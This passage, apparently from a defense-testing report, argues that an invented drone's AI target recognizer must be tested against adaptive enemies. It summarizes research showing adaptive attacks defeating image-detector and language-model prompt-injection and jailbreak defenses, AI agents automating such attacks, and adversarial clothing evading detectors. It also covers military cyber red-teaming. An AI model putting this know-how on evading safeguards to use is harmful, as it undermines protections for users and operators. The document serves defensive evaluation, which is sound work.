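At the levels where the enemy is assumed not to have the model's weights, testing with one substitute model is not enough. Mamede and colleagues found that an attack built on a single substitute can be weak, and attacks built on many can do poorly on average, even when the system has a serious vulnerability. The plan should therefore name several substitutes and ask for both the average result and the attack's best result. It should also include a cover with a random pattern, so that readers can separate the loss in performance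 caused by the design from the loss that any cloth over a launcher would cause.

The range needs only the best cover for each cell, so it needs at most seven designs, because the bottom row can share one. If the contract does not give the testers the weights, they cannot fill in the bottom row, and the report should mark it "not tested" so that readers don't mistake the blank for a pass.

Intelligence analysts would judge which row describes each opponent today and which events, such as a theft from a contractor, would move that opponent to another row. The testers could measure the drone's performance for every row without waiting for that judgment, and the official who decides on production could see how much performance depends on keeping the drone's secrets. If a drone later disappears over enemy territory, its users could check the right-hand column that day instead of waiting for a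 new test.

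## Why an adaptive enemy differs from a list of tactics

An enemy who has the drone's weights gains nothing from them until its engineers put them to use. All four knowledge levels included the assumption that engineers would spend three months designing a cover. A real enemy with the same knowledge might not make that effort, while one with very little knowledge might learn a great deal by experiment. A test plan therefore has to state both what the enemy knows and whether it adapts.

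### Knowing and adapting

An army could steal the recognizer's weights from a contractor and still hide its launchers under the usual camouflage nets because its intelligence service never told the engineers about the theft. That army would have white-box knowledge, but a test against those nets would still represent it accurately.

A different army knows nothing about the drone except that missiles often arrive after it has flown over. Its crews cover their launchers with nets, tarpaulins, carpets or anything else they can find, and the crews who survive tell others what they used. After some months, most launchers are covered with whatever works best, though nobody could explain why it works. Testing the drone against launchers under nets would therefore represent this army only at the start of the war.

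Such an army can learn the most important lessons quickly. Its crews would need to try each of two covers on only about 20 launchers to tell one that works 60 percent of the time from one that works 20 percent. They would need about 200 launchers for each cover to tell 20 percent from 10 percent. These estimates use the standard formula for comparing two rates, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

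An adaptive adversary chooses or designs its attack in response to the particular system it faces. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) calls an attack "adapted" if someone configures it in advance from knowledge of the defense, and "adaptive" if it adjusts by interacting with the defense. Most researchers use "adaptive" for both.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how much knowledge and adaptation help an attacker defeat MELON, a defense for language models. MELON tries to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read. An automated search that learned from its own results succeeded 76 percent of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge. Adaptation alone therefore accounted for most of the search's success, at least against this defense.

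### The average and the maximum

A test on a fixed list of tactics estimates an average. If *p*(*i*) is how often the enemy uses tactic *i*, and *m*(*i*) is how often that tactic makes the recognizer miss a launcher, then:

average failure = Σ *p*(*i*) × *m*(*i*)

The figures below are invented, like the drone.

| Tactic | How often the enemy uses it, *p*(*i*) | How often it works, *m*(*i*) | Contribution to the average |
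|---|---|---|---|
| Parking in shade | 40% | 10% | 4.0 points |
| Camouflage nets | 30% | 20% | 6.0 points |
| Cut branches | 20% | 15% | 3.0 points |
| Fresh paint | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| All four | 100% | | 13.5% |

The drone finds 86.5 percent of launchers, above its 80 percent requirement. Even if every launcher were under a net, the listed tactic it handles worst, the drone would still meet that requirement, but barely.

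An adaptive enemy doesn't divide its launchers among the tactics in fixed shares. It uses whatever works best, so the figure that matters is:

worst failure = max *m*(*a*), over every attack *a* that the enemy could carry out

Suppose the enemy's engineers can design a cover that hides a launcher from this recognizer 60 percent of the time. The drone then finds only 40 percent of the launchers, half of what it needs.

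The average for the listed tactics can't exceed the figure for the worst one, and if every listed tactic is feasible, that figure can't exceed the one for the worst feasible attack. Here the three figures are 13.5, 20 and 60 percent. An enemy who picks the best tactic from the list gains 6.5 percentage points over the average, and one who designs a new attack gains another 40. A reactive radar model that chooses among preset responses could represent an enemy who picks from a list, but not one who designs something new.

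Flying more sorties doesn't close the gap. The estimate of 13.5 percent has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points after 100 launchers and about 0.3 after 10,000. The larger test measures very precisely how the drone does against shade, nets, branches and paint, but none of the 10,000 launchers had a designed cover, so the test couldn't detect the 60 percent. In the formula, the cover has a *p* of zero, so the 60 percent adds nothing to the estimate.

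If testers added the cover to the list with a 1 percent share and shrank the other shares in proportion, the average would rise only to 14.0 percent, so they would still have to report the cover's result separately.

The average is the right figure for rain or dust, which don't respond to the drone. It is also about right for an enemy that can't see what works, or that sees it but can't change what its crews do.

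Developers with time to fix only one weakness will choose differently depending on which figure they want to improve. Suppose they can halve the success rate of any one attack. Working on nets lowers the average by 3 points, more than any other choice. Working on the cover leaves the average unchanged but cuts the worst failure rate from 60 to 30 percent. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) derived a general version of this for defending a set of sites in *Nature plays with dice*. They found that the best policy against chance is to concentrate money where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an enemy who chooses is to spread it so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

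### When the enemy does its own research

Another weakness of the usage shares is that they rest on the defender's knowledge, while the enemy acts on its own. Brown and Cox (2011) worked through the consequences in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, responding to Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and that of an engineering failure.

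In their example, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one plan's target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both targets lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. An analyst who knows these odds predicts plan B and protects only its target.

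But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40 percent chance that it won't, in which case the attacker switches to A. Protecting only against B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000, so the analyst's odds led to the worse decision even though they were accurate.

The attacker's research doesn't always matter. If it could only change the 60 percent to 80 or 40, and the 30 percent to 35 or 25, the attacker would choose B every time and the analyst would be right. When the defender can't tell what the attacker will learn, Brown and Cox recommend the defense with the smallest maximum expected loss across all the attack probabilities that are still possible.

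In National Academies Press' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, an expert committee had earlier raised the same objection to the department's 2006 assessment, saying it treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. The committee wanted models of intelligent adversaries who try to get the most out of their resources. In one such model, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage. The committee conceded that this was very conservative but added that "that is what good management does". It also recommended red teaming, in which people play the enemy and try to win, but noted that red teaming exposes weaknesses and does not determine which defenses to buy.

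Planning for the maximum requires the same limits on the enemy's resources as testing against feasible attacks. Intelligence analysts would still have to estimate those limits, but they could spend much less time estimating how often the enemy will use nets.

### Defenses that passed fixed tests

Researchers have repeatedly found that AI defenses perform much worse against attacks designed for them than against standard attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses for image recognizers that a leading conference had accepted that year, all of which were supposed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven worked mainly by making it hard for standard attack programs to calculate how to change a picture, and did much less to make the recognizer harder to fool. Attacks tailored to each defense broke six of the seven completely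 and one partly. The other two defenses, which trained the recognizer on attacked pictures, kept 47 and 15 percent accuracy under attack.

Developers of defenses against adversarial examples then took up adaptive testing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defenses they examined, almost all of which had already faced adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one. Reused this way, the attack is just another entry on a fixed list. A military tester would make the same mistake by flying this year's recognizer over covers designed to defeat last year's recognizer.

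Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 defenses meant to protect language models from either prompt injections or jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but most failed more than 90 percent of the time against adaptive attacks. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, for example, rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters that look for malicious text, still failed 71 percent of the time.

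On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in every case. This is partly a comparison of one program with a crowd, but a test that relies only on automated search could still miss attacks that people would find.

Later work has found the same pattern with smaller numbers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defenses that did best on fixed tests, including MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, failed up to 50 percent of the time under adaptive attack. The experiment used only 40 cases, which the researchers picked for being vulnerable, so the rate for ordinary cases could be lower. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of Google's own models, describes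 fixed attacks as a useful baseline but finds that they often miss what a resourceful attacker can do.

A saved set of attacks is still useful for comparing versions of a system. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model trained to attack other models. When its developers replayed some of its saved attacks, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on newer ones, which suggests the newer models resist those attacks better. Replaying them doesn't test how the newer models would handle new attacks, and GPT-Red still had some success against every model it trained on.

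Adapting an attack used to require an expert. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". By early 2025, AI agents tested in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) could break 13 to 21 percent of real published defenses without help. In *Claudini* (2026), AI research agents found attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The need for expertise was one of the better reasons to expect that few enemies would adapt, and AI is reducing that need.

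### Patterns on real cloth

Most of those results concern text, where an attacker can write anything, while an army has to work with cloth, weather and distance. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest physical parallel to the patterned cover, an experiment that used patterns printed on shirts and trousers to hide people from a detector. Two actors turned in circles in front of a camera, and the researchers counted the video frames in which the detector failed to find them.

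The table covers the plain detector and two hardened versions, one trained on attacked pictures and one that clips unusually strong signals inside the model.

| Detector | Clothes designed against the plain detector | Clothes designed against the trained version | Clothes designed against the clipping version | Clothes designed against all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96% | 68% | 78% | 96% |
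| Trained on attacked pictures | 5% | 77% | 8% | 65% |
| Clips strong signals | 95% | 47% | 99% | 98% |

A tester might evaluate the detector trained on attacked pictures with a list that contains only the clothes designed against the other two detectors. The tester would record failure rates of 5 and 8 percent and could easily conclude that the training had solved the problem. Clothes designed against this detector raise the failure rate to 77 percent, which testing more frames of the first two outfits would not have revealed.

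The enemy also does not need to know exactly which defense it faces. The outfit designed against all three detectors worked at least about 65 percent of the time against each of nine defenses, seven of which had played no part in its design. In digital tests, random patterns had little effect on most of the defenses, so the design mattered, not just the presence of cloth.

Fixed tests can also leave out a change as simple as the size of the patch. Earlier tests of such defenses had mostly kept the patch at one size relative to the person. Zhang and colleagues made it up to one and a half times as wide and redesigned it against the clipping defense. At the largest size, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one. Enlarging a patch designed against the undefended detector did not remove the defense's advantage, so the attacker had to both enlarge the patch and redesign it.

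These tests took place within several meters of a camera. Most of the defenses did better as the actors moved farther away, but every defense failed more than 20 percent of the time at every distance tested. A drone's camera at altitude would capture much less detail.

Averages can hide failures even when testers use only standard attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defenses across 11 detectors, using patches from 13 attack methods. It scored how well each defended detector found people, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A defense called Zmask averaged 56.7, but its worst score was 6.4. The best defense, NutNet, averaged 76.5 with a worst score of 55.8. A buyer who saw only the averages would know that NutNet was better, but not that Zmask sometimes left the detector almost unable to find people.

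### What a failed search leaves open

If testers try hard but fail to design a cover that works, the drone may be robust or the testers may have missed a design. Suppose they try 1,000 patterns, chosen at random from a million, and none works. They can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of the million work. Almost 3,000 patterns could still work, and any one of them would be enough for the enemy.

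Guided searches are much more efficient than random ones, but they can fail in ways that make a weak system look strong. According to Athalye and colleagues, something is wrong with the search if random changes succeed where it fails, if an attacker without the model's weights does better than one who has them, or if the attack doesn't always succeed even when it can change the picture without limit. A military test report could include these checks with little extra work.

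Standard software doesn't remove the problem. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) concerns a family of image defenses that add dummy answers to the model's list of possible labels. Common attack packages stop when the model gives a dummy answer and count it as a success, although it does the defender no harm. They therefore make the defense look far more robust than it is.

When a defense survives an adaptive attack, sometimes nobody can yet tell whether the defense is strong or the attack was poorly optimized. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past many defenses but hardly affected one called PAD. They attribute this partly to PAD's complexity, which makes an attack hard to optimize. That is only mildly reassuring, because the seven defenses in the 2018 results had once looked strong for a similar reason. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too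 slow for most drones.

Nasr and colleagues accept that testing cannot prove a defense robust, and that a good test can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated test for AI agents with a similar limit. A low score means only that an average attacker would find it hard to do better within the same budget. The test's search also sometimes did worse than a simple fixed attack, so testers should keep the old tactics in the test and report whichever attack did best.

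Finding a successful attack can also mislead testers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to work against every attack. That criticism is fair for a cover that works only at noon and from one altitude. To address it, testers can fly over the cover at several heights and times of day and report all the results.

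### What a certified bound covers

A search can show only that the worst failure is at least as bad as what it found. A certified bound limits the failure from the other side, by proving that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer:

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *S*

Here *x* is the original picture, *F*(*x*) is the model's answer, and *S* is the set of altered pictures that the proof covers. *CertMask* (2025) notes that such guarantees hold even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

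Unfortunately, *S* is usually small. In randomized smoothing, a common method, the model examines many copies of a picture with random noise added and gives the most frequent answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of the guarantee as:

*r* = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*E*₀) − Φ⁻¹(*E*₁)]

σ is the amount of noise, *E*₀ is a cautiously low estimate of the leading answer's share of the votes, and *E*₁ is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With σ at 0.25 and shares of 90 and 10 percent, *r* is about 0.32. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A cover that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.3 each is at a distance of about 9.5, roughly 30 times *r*, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

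According to *LipNeXt* (2026), randomized smoothing also requires running the model thousands to tens of thousands of times for each picture, and a small chance remains that the guarantee is wrong.

Other methods defend against patches directly. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certified a system that labels several objects in one picture. The system's average precision was 85.3 percent on unaltered pictures, with a guaranteed 44.9 percent against any single patch covering about 2 percent of the picture. Larger patches are much harder to defend against. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that two existing methods could not give a useful guarantee for any picture in a standard collection once the patch covered about a quarter of the picture. The defender also usually has to fix the patch size in advance, and the enemy can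 choose a different one.

The method that Jacob and colleagues build on blocks out parts of the picture in turn, so that at least one of the masks hides the patch. When the patch is a patterned cover over a launcher, a mask that hides the cover also hides the launcher. This is a problem even if the cover fills less than 2 percent of the picture from the drone's altitude.

A certificate also doesn't show that the model's answer is right. Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defense science organization, point out that a picture can receive a certificate after an attacker has already altered it. If a cover has fooled the recognizer, the certificate may guarantee that the recognizer will keep reporting "no launcher" after small further changes. They add that the usual bounds are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture, which happens whenever a drone turns.

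### Reporting failure against effort

Testers can't measure the worst failure exactly, but they can report how quickly failure rises as the attacker works harder. In the invented figures below, the enemy can experiment on a captured drone but doesn't have the recognizer's weights.

| Time allowed | Pictures shown to the recognizer | Computing, in processor-hours | Highest miss rate found |
|---|---|---|---|
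| None, listed tactics only | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| One engineer, one week | 200 | 5 | 28% |
| Two engineers, one month | 10,000 | 200 | 45% |
| Five engineers, three months | 100,000 | 5,000 | 60% |

The miss rate can't fall from one row to the next, because a larger team can always use the smaller team's best cover. One engineer needs at most a week to make this drone miss its requirement, which reporting only "60 percent" would not have shown. The rate is still rising in the last row, so a larger effort would probably find something worse. If the rate had leveled off and the search had passed the checks for a broken search, readers could be somewhat more confident that it was near the limit.

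Time, queries and computing need separate columns because enemies differ in which of these they lack. An army with one damaged drone may be able to query it only a few hundred times, however many computers it owns, while an army with a good substitute model can query that model as often as its computers allow.

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defense that falls to a cluster of processors running for 24 hours shouldn't count as secure. That rule makes sense for software that anyone can attack for years, but for a weapon, the delay itself may be useful. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014) simulated attackers facing a network that keeps changing and found that the most important factor was how long an attacker needed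 to build an attack relative to the length of the encounter. If the drone's developers retrain the recognizer every two months and the enemy needs three months to design a cover, the cover may arrive too late, unless it also works on the retrained version.

The report should also describe failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues observe that papers on attacks typically present only the final, successful version, so readers can't tell what else the researchers tried. A military reader needs that information even more when nothing worked, because testers could report "no effective cover found" after three months of serious work or after one afternoon.

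Each row also needs a date. If an AI agent can soon do in a day what now takes two engineers a month, a much weaker enemy will be able to make the drone miss 45 percent of the time, even though the drone has not changed.

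## What cyber testing shows about emulating an informed enemy

Military testers have played an adaptive enemy with inside knowledge on computer networks for more than a decade. They give the team playing the enemy a detailed account of a system's weaknesses before it attacks, without waiting for evidence that a real opponent knows them. They could test the drone's recognizer in much the same way, although parts of the method depend on features of ordinary software that a trained model lacks.

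### An open search, then an attack

The method dates from DOT&E's 2014 memo *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs*, which replaced a six-step process with two assessments. Programs on the oversight list had to carry out both if their system exchanged data in both directions with an outside network.

In the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, a team looks for weaknesses with help from the people who run the system. The team reads design documents, inspects equipment, interviews staff, runs automated scans and checks whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses it finds. In the adversarial assessment that follows, a team certified by the National Security Agency (NSA) plays the enemy while typical users carry out a mission and network defenders try to stop the attack. Testers measure how long the defenders take to notice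 each intrusion, contain it and restore what the unit has lost, and how much worse the unit does its job.

Suppose the drone sends its reports to a ground station. During the cooperative assessment, the team finds that anyone with a maintenance laptop can alter the station's map files. The team then uses that weakness in the adversarial assessment to shift the reported launcher positions by two kilometers, and testers record whether anyone notices before a missile crew fires at the wrong location.

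A later memo (DOT&E, 2018) kept the two assessments. In 2024, the Department of Defense manual on survivability replaced that memo. The manual kept the division, under the names "cooperative test" and "adversarial test", and applied it to every kind of threat. Deliberately damaging part of a ship to see what stops working is now a cooperative test. Searching for patterned covers with help from the recognizer's developers would also fit the definition.

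### Access without proof

The 2014 memo lets the attacking team use the cooperative findings if it has had too little opportunity for its own reconnaissance, or if testers want the attack to include every critical vulnerability. Neither reason depends on what a real enemy knows. A state might study a network for a year and a test team for only two weeks, so testers give the team information to make up for the missing time.

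OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) describes how the Navy's operational testers do this. The cooperative team must have full access to the system and help from engineers who know it. Planners collect network diagrams, software versions and firewall settings, then trace the paths an attacker could take to the components that matter most to the mission. The team uses the findings to help write attack storyboards for an insider, an outsider and a "nearsider", roughly someone who can reach the equipment but is not an authorized user.

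The Department of Defense manual requires testers to run cyber tests from three starting conditions: the enemy has no physical or logical access, virtual access alone, or both physical and virtual access. (It seems to use "virtual" and "logical" for the same thing, the ability to reach a system through its software.) Testers can skip a condition only if it does not apply to the system. A program manager could therefore drop virtual access for a system with no data connections, but not merely because no intelligence report mentions an enemy who has it. Whoever wants to leave out a starting condition has to justify doing so, whereas with a patterned cover, whoever wants to include the attack has to justify it.

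The freedom of exploration that the manual allows also lets the team follow up what it discovers during the test, although a cautious test plan could remove most of that freedom. OPTEVFOR fixes only the objectives in the plan. An objective might be to gain access to the ground station, stay there unnoticed and corrupt the launcher positions. The team chooses its techniques as it learns about the system, so the planners do not have to predict them all months ahead.

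### Where the validated threat comes in

The 2014 memo also requires the unit to withstand "validated and representative cyber threat activity". Its checklists cover whether the intelligence community has validated the threat and whether the team will portray it. The checklist for test plans directs planners to consider the enemy's intent and potential ways in, which are broader than particular techniques. Analysts can therefore describe an attacker's aims and resources and leave the team to find the weakness, although a strict reading of the requirement for a validated threat could limit the team to techniques that analysts have already seen.

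The memo also has testers grade the difficulty of each technique. Someone without formal training could carry out a low-difficulty technique, while a high-difficulty one takes state-of-the-art training and ample support, such as a nation state's. If an official reads that the team corrupted the map files with a low-difficulty technique, the official knows that almost any opponent could do the same.

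After the test, OPTEVFOR weighs an attack's realism again when it decides how severe each deficiency is. The table applies the main factors OPTEVFOR considers to a cover that engineers designed using the recognizer's weights.

| Consideration | What OPTEVFOR asks | Answer for the patterned cover |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | What physical security must the enemy get past? | None to hang the cover, but it needs a captured drone or a theft to get the weights |
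| Credentials | Does the enemy need special log-in details? | Only if it steals the weights over a network |
| Knowledge | Does the attack need specialized knowledge of the target? | Yes, the weights |
| Technical complexity | Does it need custom development or only public code? | A custom pattern, though public code could do much of the search |
| Simulated steps | What did the testers assume instead of doing? | The theft of the weights |

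A skeptic could use these answers to argue for a lower severity rating, but the finding would still be in the report. By contrast, a cover that analysts reject years earlier, when they write the threat assessment, is never tested on the range. Evidence about the enemy therefore affects how seriously officials take a weakness, and they can reassess it if a drone goes missing.

### What a white card lets a test conclude

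Some steps in an attack are too dangerous or too difficult to carry out, so testers simulate them with a white card. For example, a referee might announce that the enemy now controls the ground station's main computer, and the test continues from there.

The 2014 memo allows white cards when the system is too fragile or too important to attack for real, or when the team has failed to get in but the testers still want to see how the unit would respond. The 2024 manual's definition mentions only cases where live testing is "expensive and impractical". Testers must report every white card and describe its results and effects.

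A white card supports a conditional conclusion. If an intrusion is the only thing that could make the mission fail, then:

*P*(mission fails) = *P*(enemy gets in) × *P*(mission fails, given that the enemy is in)

Suppose the team tries ten times to enter the ground station and fails each time. The referee then issues white cards for ten trials, and the unit's mission fails in seven of them. This gives an estimate of 70 percent for the last term. It does not show that the mission would fail 70 percent of the time, because the referee granted the team access it had failed to gain itself.

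The ten failures also don't show that a break-in is impossible. If the attempts were independent, the failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the 70 percent figure is accurate, the overall risk could be as high as 18 percent. This estimate applies only to attackers about as good as this team, and a better team might get in on the first day.

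Readers also need to know why the referee issued a card. Ten failed attempts before the card are some evidence that the defenses work, but if the referee issued it because the computer was too valuable to risk, nobody has tested them.

The Navy limits which components can be excluded from cyber testing. The program office, the equipment's owner or a responsible technical authority may declare a component off-limits, normally because an attack could disrupt real operations, injure someone, cause irreversible effects or damage the surroundings. A shortage of spare parts is not a sufficient reason on its own. The program office must propose another way to evaluate any excluded component. OPTEVFOR's team does not carry out destructive attacks, and according to the handbook, the effects seen in an adversarial assessment may be milder than those the deficiency reports describe.

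### Short tests and stretched teams

A red team that knows a system's layout still needs time and skill to attack it, and the operational test office has reported shortages of both for years. MeriTalk reports that the office's fiscal 2018 findings drew on 50 assessments with commands and services and nearly 70 test events. Red teams were finding it harder to break in, but the office estimated that defenses were not improving faster than foreign capabilities were growing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the office also called for additional and more advanced red teams.

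BloombergQuint's *The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Is Falling Behind* also reports that the red teams run by one Army office carried out more than 200 penetration events that year, and that red teams needed more time in a growing number of cases. The longer times are a good sign for the defenses, but they also make a fixed test window more misleading. If a team that used to need eight days now needs fifteen, the system goes from failing a ten-day test to passing it, even though an enemy with a year would still get in.

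DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal 2019 drew on nearly 40 assessments and more than 60 test events. It described a "widening gap" between the red teams' capabilities and those of nation states, and warned that portraying the threat incompletely could give troops and network owners false confidence. The counts of assessments and events do not measure the size of that gap.

The office's January 2022 report was more specific about the causes. As quoted by Breaking Defense (2022), the most frequent problems included too little time on the network, limited tools, weaknesses in tactics, unrealistic rules of engagement and a lack of planning for a full campaign. More staff would help with some of these, but rules of engagement are a choice. If a team may not touch a network at night, or has to stop once defenders notice it, it is following limits that a real enemy would ignore.

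In its fiscal 2022 report, DOT&E wrote that persistent shortages of people and resources continued to limit the department's ability to test against teams portraying nation states. DefenseScoop reports that the office linked the wider cyber shortfalls to the rapid loss of talent to private industry. For fiscal 2024, DOT&E judged the adequacy of testing in 252 cases and found it only partly adequate in 61 and inadequate in 24, together about a third. A failure to test against all relevant threats, including cyber, was one of several causes. DOT&E's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), was published in March 2026 and still lists cyber among the test capability gaps the department must address.

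According to OPTEVFOR's handbook, planning should start at least nine months before the test, and a large ship may need more than a year. Late documents have historically caused the biggest delays, and a vendor's refusal to release proprietary information can limit the test. Many programs share one red team, which consists mostly of contractors. As of October 2025, that team could work only on site, so the Navy had to borrow another team for a remote attack.

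These weaknesses make a failed attack harder to interpret than a successful one. According to BloombergQuint, testers carried out three successful attacks on Genesis, a health records system, and the test office concluded that it was "not survivable" against cyberattack. If the team was less capable than a hostile state, its success is more worrying, unless it had access that no enemy could obtain. When an understaffed team fails, the system may be secure or the team may have run out of time.

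The Department of Defense manual requires testers to report the time spent at the keyboard, the tools used and the result for every cyber activity, successful or not. These details help readers judge a failure.

### From access to knowledge

The access an attacker starts with in a cyber test corresponds roughly to the knowledge an enemy starts with in a test of the recognizer. The recall figures below are for the invented drone when the enemy has three months to design a cover.

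| Starting access in a cyber test | Rough equivalent for the recognizer | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Neither physical nor virtual | Public facts only | 84% |
| Virtual only | Weights copied from a contractor's network | 12% |
| Physical and virtual | The weights and a captured drone | 12% |
| Physical only (not on the manual's list) | Public facts and a captured drone whose weights the enemy cannot read | 56% |

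If testers copied the manual's three conditions exactly, they would see the drone either pass or fail completely. They would miss the intermediate case, which is one of the most likely because drones crash and an enemy can recover them. OPTEVFOR's nearsider is closer to that case.

The comparison is weaker once the defenders respond. On a network, they can close a stolen account, and the intruder has to start again. They cannot take back recognizer weights that an enemy has copied, and the enemy can keep designing covers for as long as the drone uses that recognizer or a similar one. A test that assumes stolen weights should therefore account for months of enemy work, not just one raid.

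The team could get those weights through a white card. The referee would announce that the enemy has stolen them, the program office would hand them to the team, and the engineers would design a real cover. Testers could then report that the drone finds 12 percent of covered launchers if the enemy has the weights.

A white card would be much less useful than the cover itself. The referee could announce that the recognizer has missed a launcher, and testers could usefully learn whether the analysts find it some other way, but this would not show whether anyone can make a working cover. A program should not be able to meet the requirement for evasion testing with a white card, especially since printing a few sheets of cloth is practical and not very expensive.

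Testers may also have trouble timing the response. A network intruder often leaves traces in a log that defenders can search for. But when a cover hides a launcher from the recognizer, the drone sends no report, just as it would over an empty field, and the unit may not realize anything is wrong until the launcher fires. Testers could still measure how often analysts check the raw pictures without an alert and whether they recognize the covered launcher.

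### Who could play this enemy

An NSA-certified red team may be very good at breaking into networks but have nobody who can design a pattern to fool an image recognizer. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for several new technologies, including AI. The survivability manual also requires a military service to certify teams that test against threats in the electromagnetic spectrum, but it has no equivalent requirement for teams that attack AI models.

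The manual does call for experts on "AI-based threats" in the group that plans live fire testing. The phrase more naturally means people who know about enemy weapons that use AI, though it could mean people who know how to attack a model. A program could include an expert on hostile drone swarms and still have nobody who can fool its own recognizer.

Testers have added specialist skills to red teams before. DefenseScoop reports that the operational test office worked with an Air Force office on cyberattacks delivered by radio, and that they helped develop ways to reduce the effects in a small number of major exercises in fiscal 2023. OPTEVFOR brings in outside organizations when its own team lacks a skill, and includes them in planning from the start. A program could add two or three machine-learning engineers to a red team in the same way, if someone identified the need nine months ahead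 and the program office paid for them.

Exercises could also give testers more chances to fly the drone over covers. DOT&E pays for red teams to play realistic adversaries in major exercises under a program that dates from fiscal 2003, according to its fiscal 2023 report. The survivability manual allows testers to use exercise data where appropriate. A team could bring covers to an exercise that the drone's users already planned to attend. This would cost less than a separate test and would show how the unit copes when it has other things to worry about.

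### Why a retest needs a new attack

When a cyber test finds a flaw, the usual next step is to fix it and repeat the attack. This works fairly well for software because many flaws can be traced to specific lines of code. A programmer finds the lines that let any laptop alter the map files, adds a check, and can usually explain why the old attack no longer works. The flaw may also be listed in the National Vulnerability Database, so other programs that use the same software can look for it. The Department of Defense manual requires cyber test tools to cover this government database.

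When a recognizer misses covered launchers, the error comes from all its weights together rather than from a line of code that developers could fix, so they can usually only retrain it or add a defense around it. Retraining on pictures of the cover may teach it only that pattern and leave it vulnerable to a new one, as happened in the clothing experiment to the detector trained on attacked pictures.

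Under the manual, testers use the previously approved plan for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken anything and that old faults are gone. That is reasonable for the ground station, but testing the recognizer this way would only mean flying over last year's cover again. The team therefore also needs the new weights and enough time to design another cover.

OPTEVFOR's rules for deciding on a retest would partly allow for this. Its planners ask whether the program has corrected known deficiencies, whether any change has opened a new path for attack, and whether new threats have appeared. If every answer is no, the system may not need another test. Planners should answer yes to at least one question after a recognizer is retrained, if they count new weights as a change to the system. They might still answer no to all three for an unchanged recognizer, even if better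 search tools have made covers much easier to design since the last test.

OPTEVFOR can also check whether a program has fixed specific deficiencies without repeating the whole evaluation. Under its handbook, passing this check does not change a system's rating from "Not Cyber Survivable" to "Cyber Survivable". The same rule would suit a recognizer that has passed tests only against the cover an enemy used last year.

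## Two earlier cases: missile defense decoys and electronic warfare

Missile defense and electronic warfare testers have also had to represent an enemy who designs equipment to counter the system under test. American intelligence agencies expected such an enemy to use decoys against missile defenses, but for decades the flight tests included only decoys that were easy to identify. Electronic warfare testers have built imitation enemy radars that respond to jamming during the test.

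### A warhead among balloons

By the late 1990s the Pentagon was developing a National Missile Defense to protect the United States from a few long-range missiles fired by a country such as North Korea. Each interceptor would carry a kill vehicle into space, where it would find the warhead with infrared sensors and destroy it by ramming. Air slows a light decoy balloon much more than a heavy warhead, but in space the two travel together, so the defense has to work out which object is the warhead, a task engineers call discrimination.

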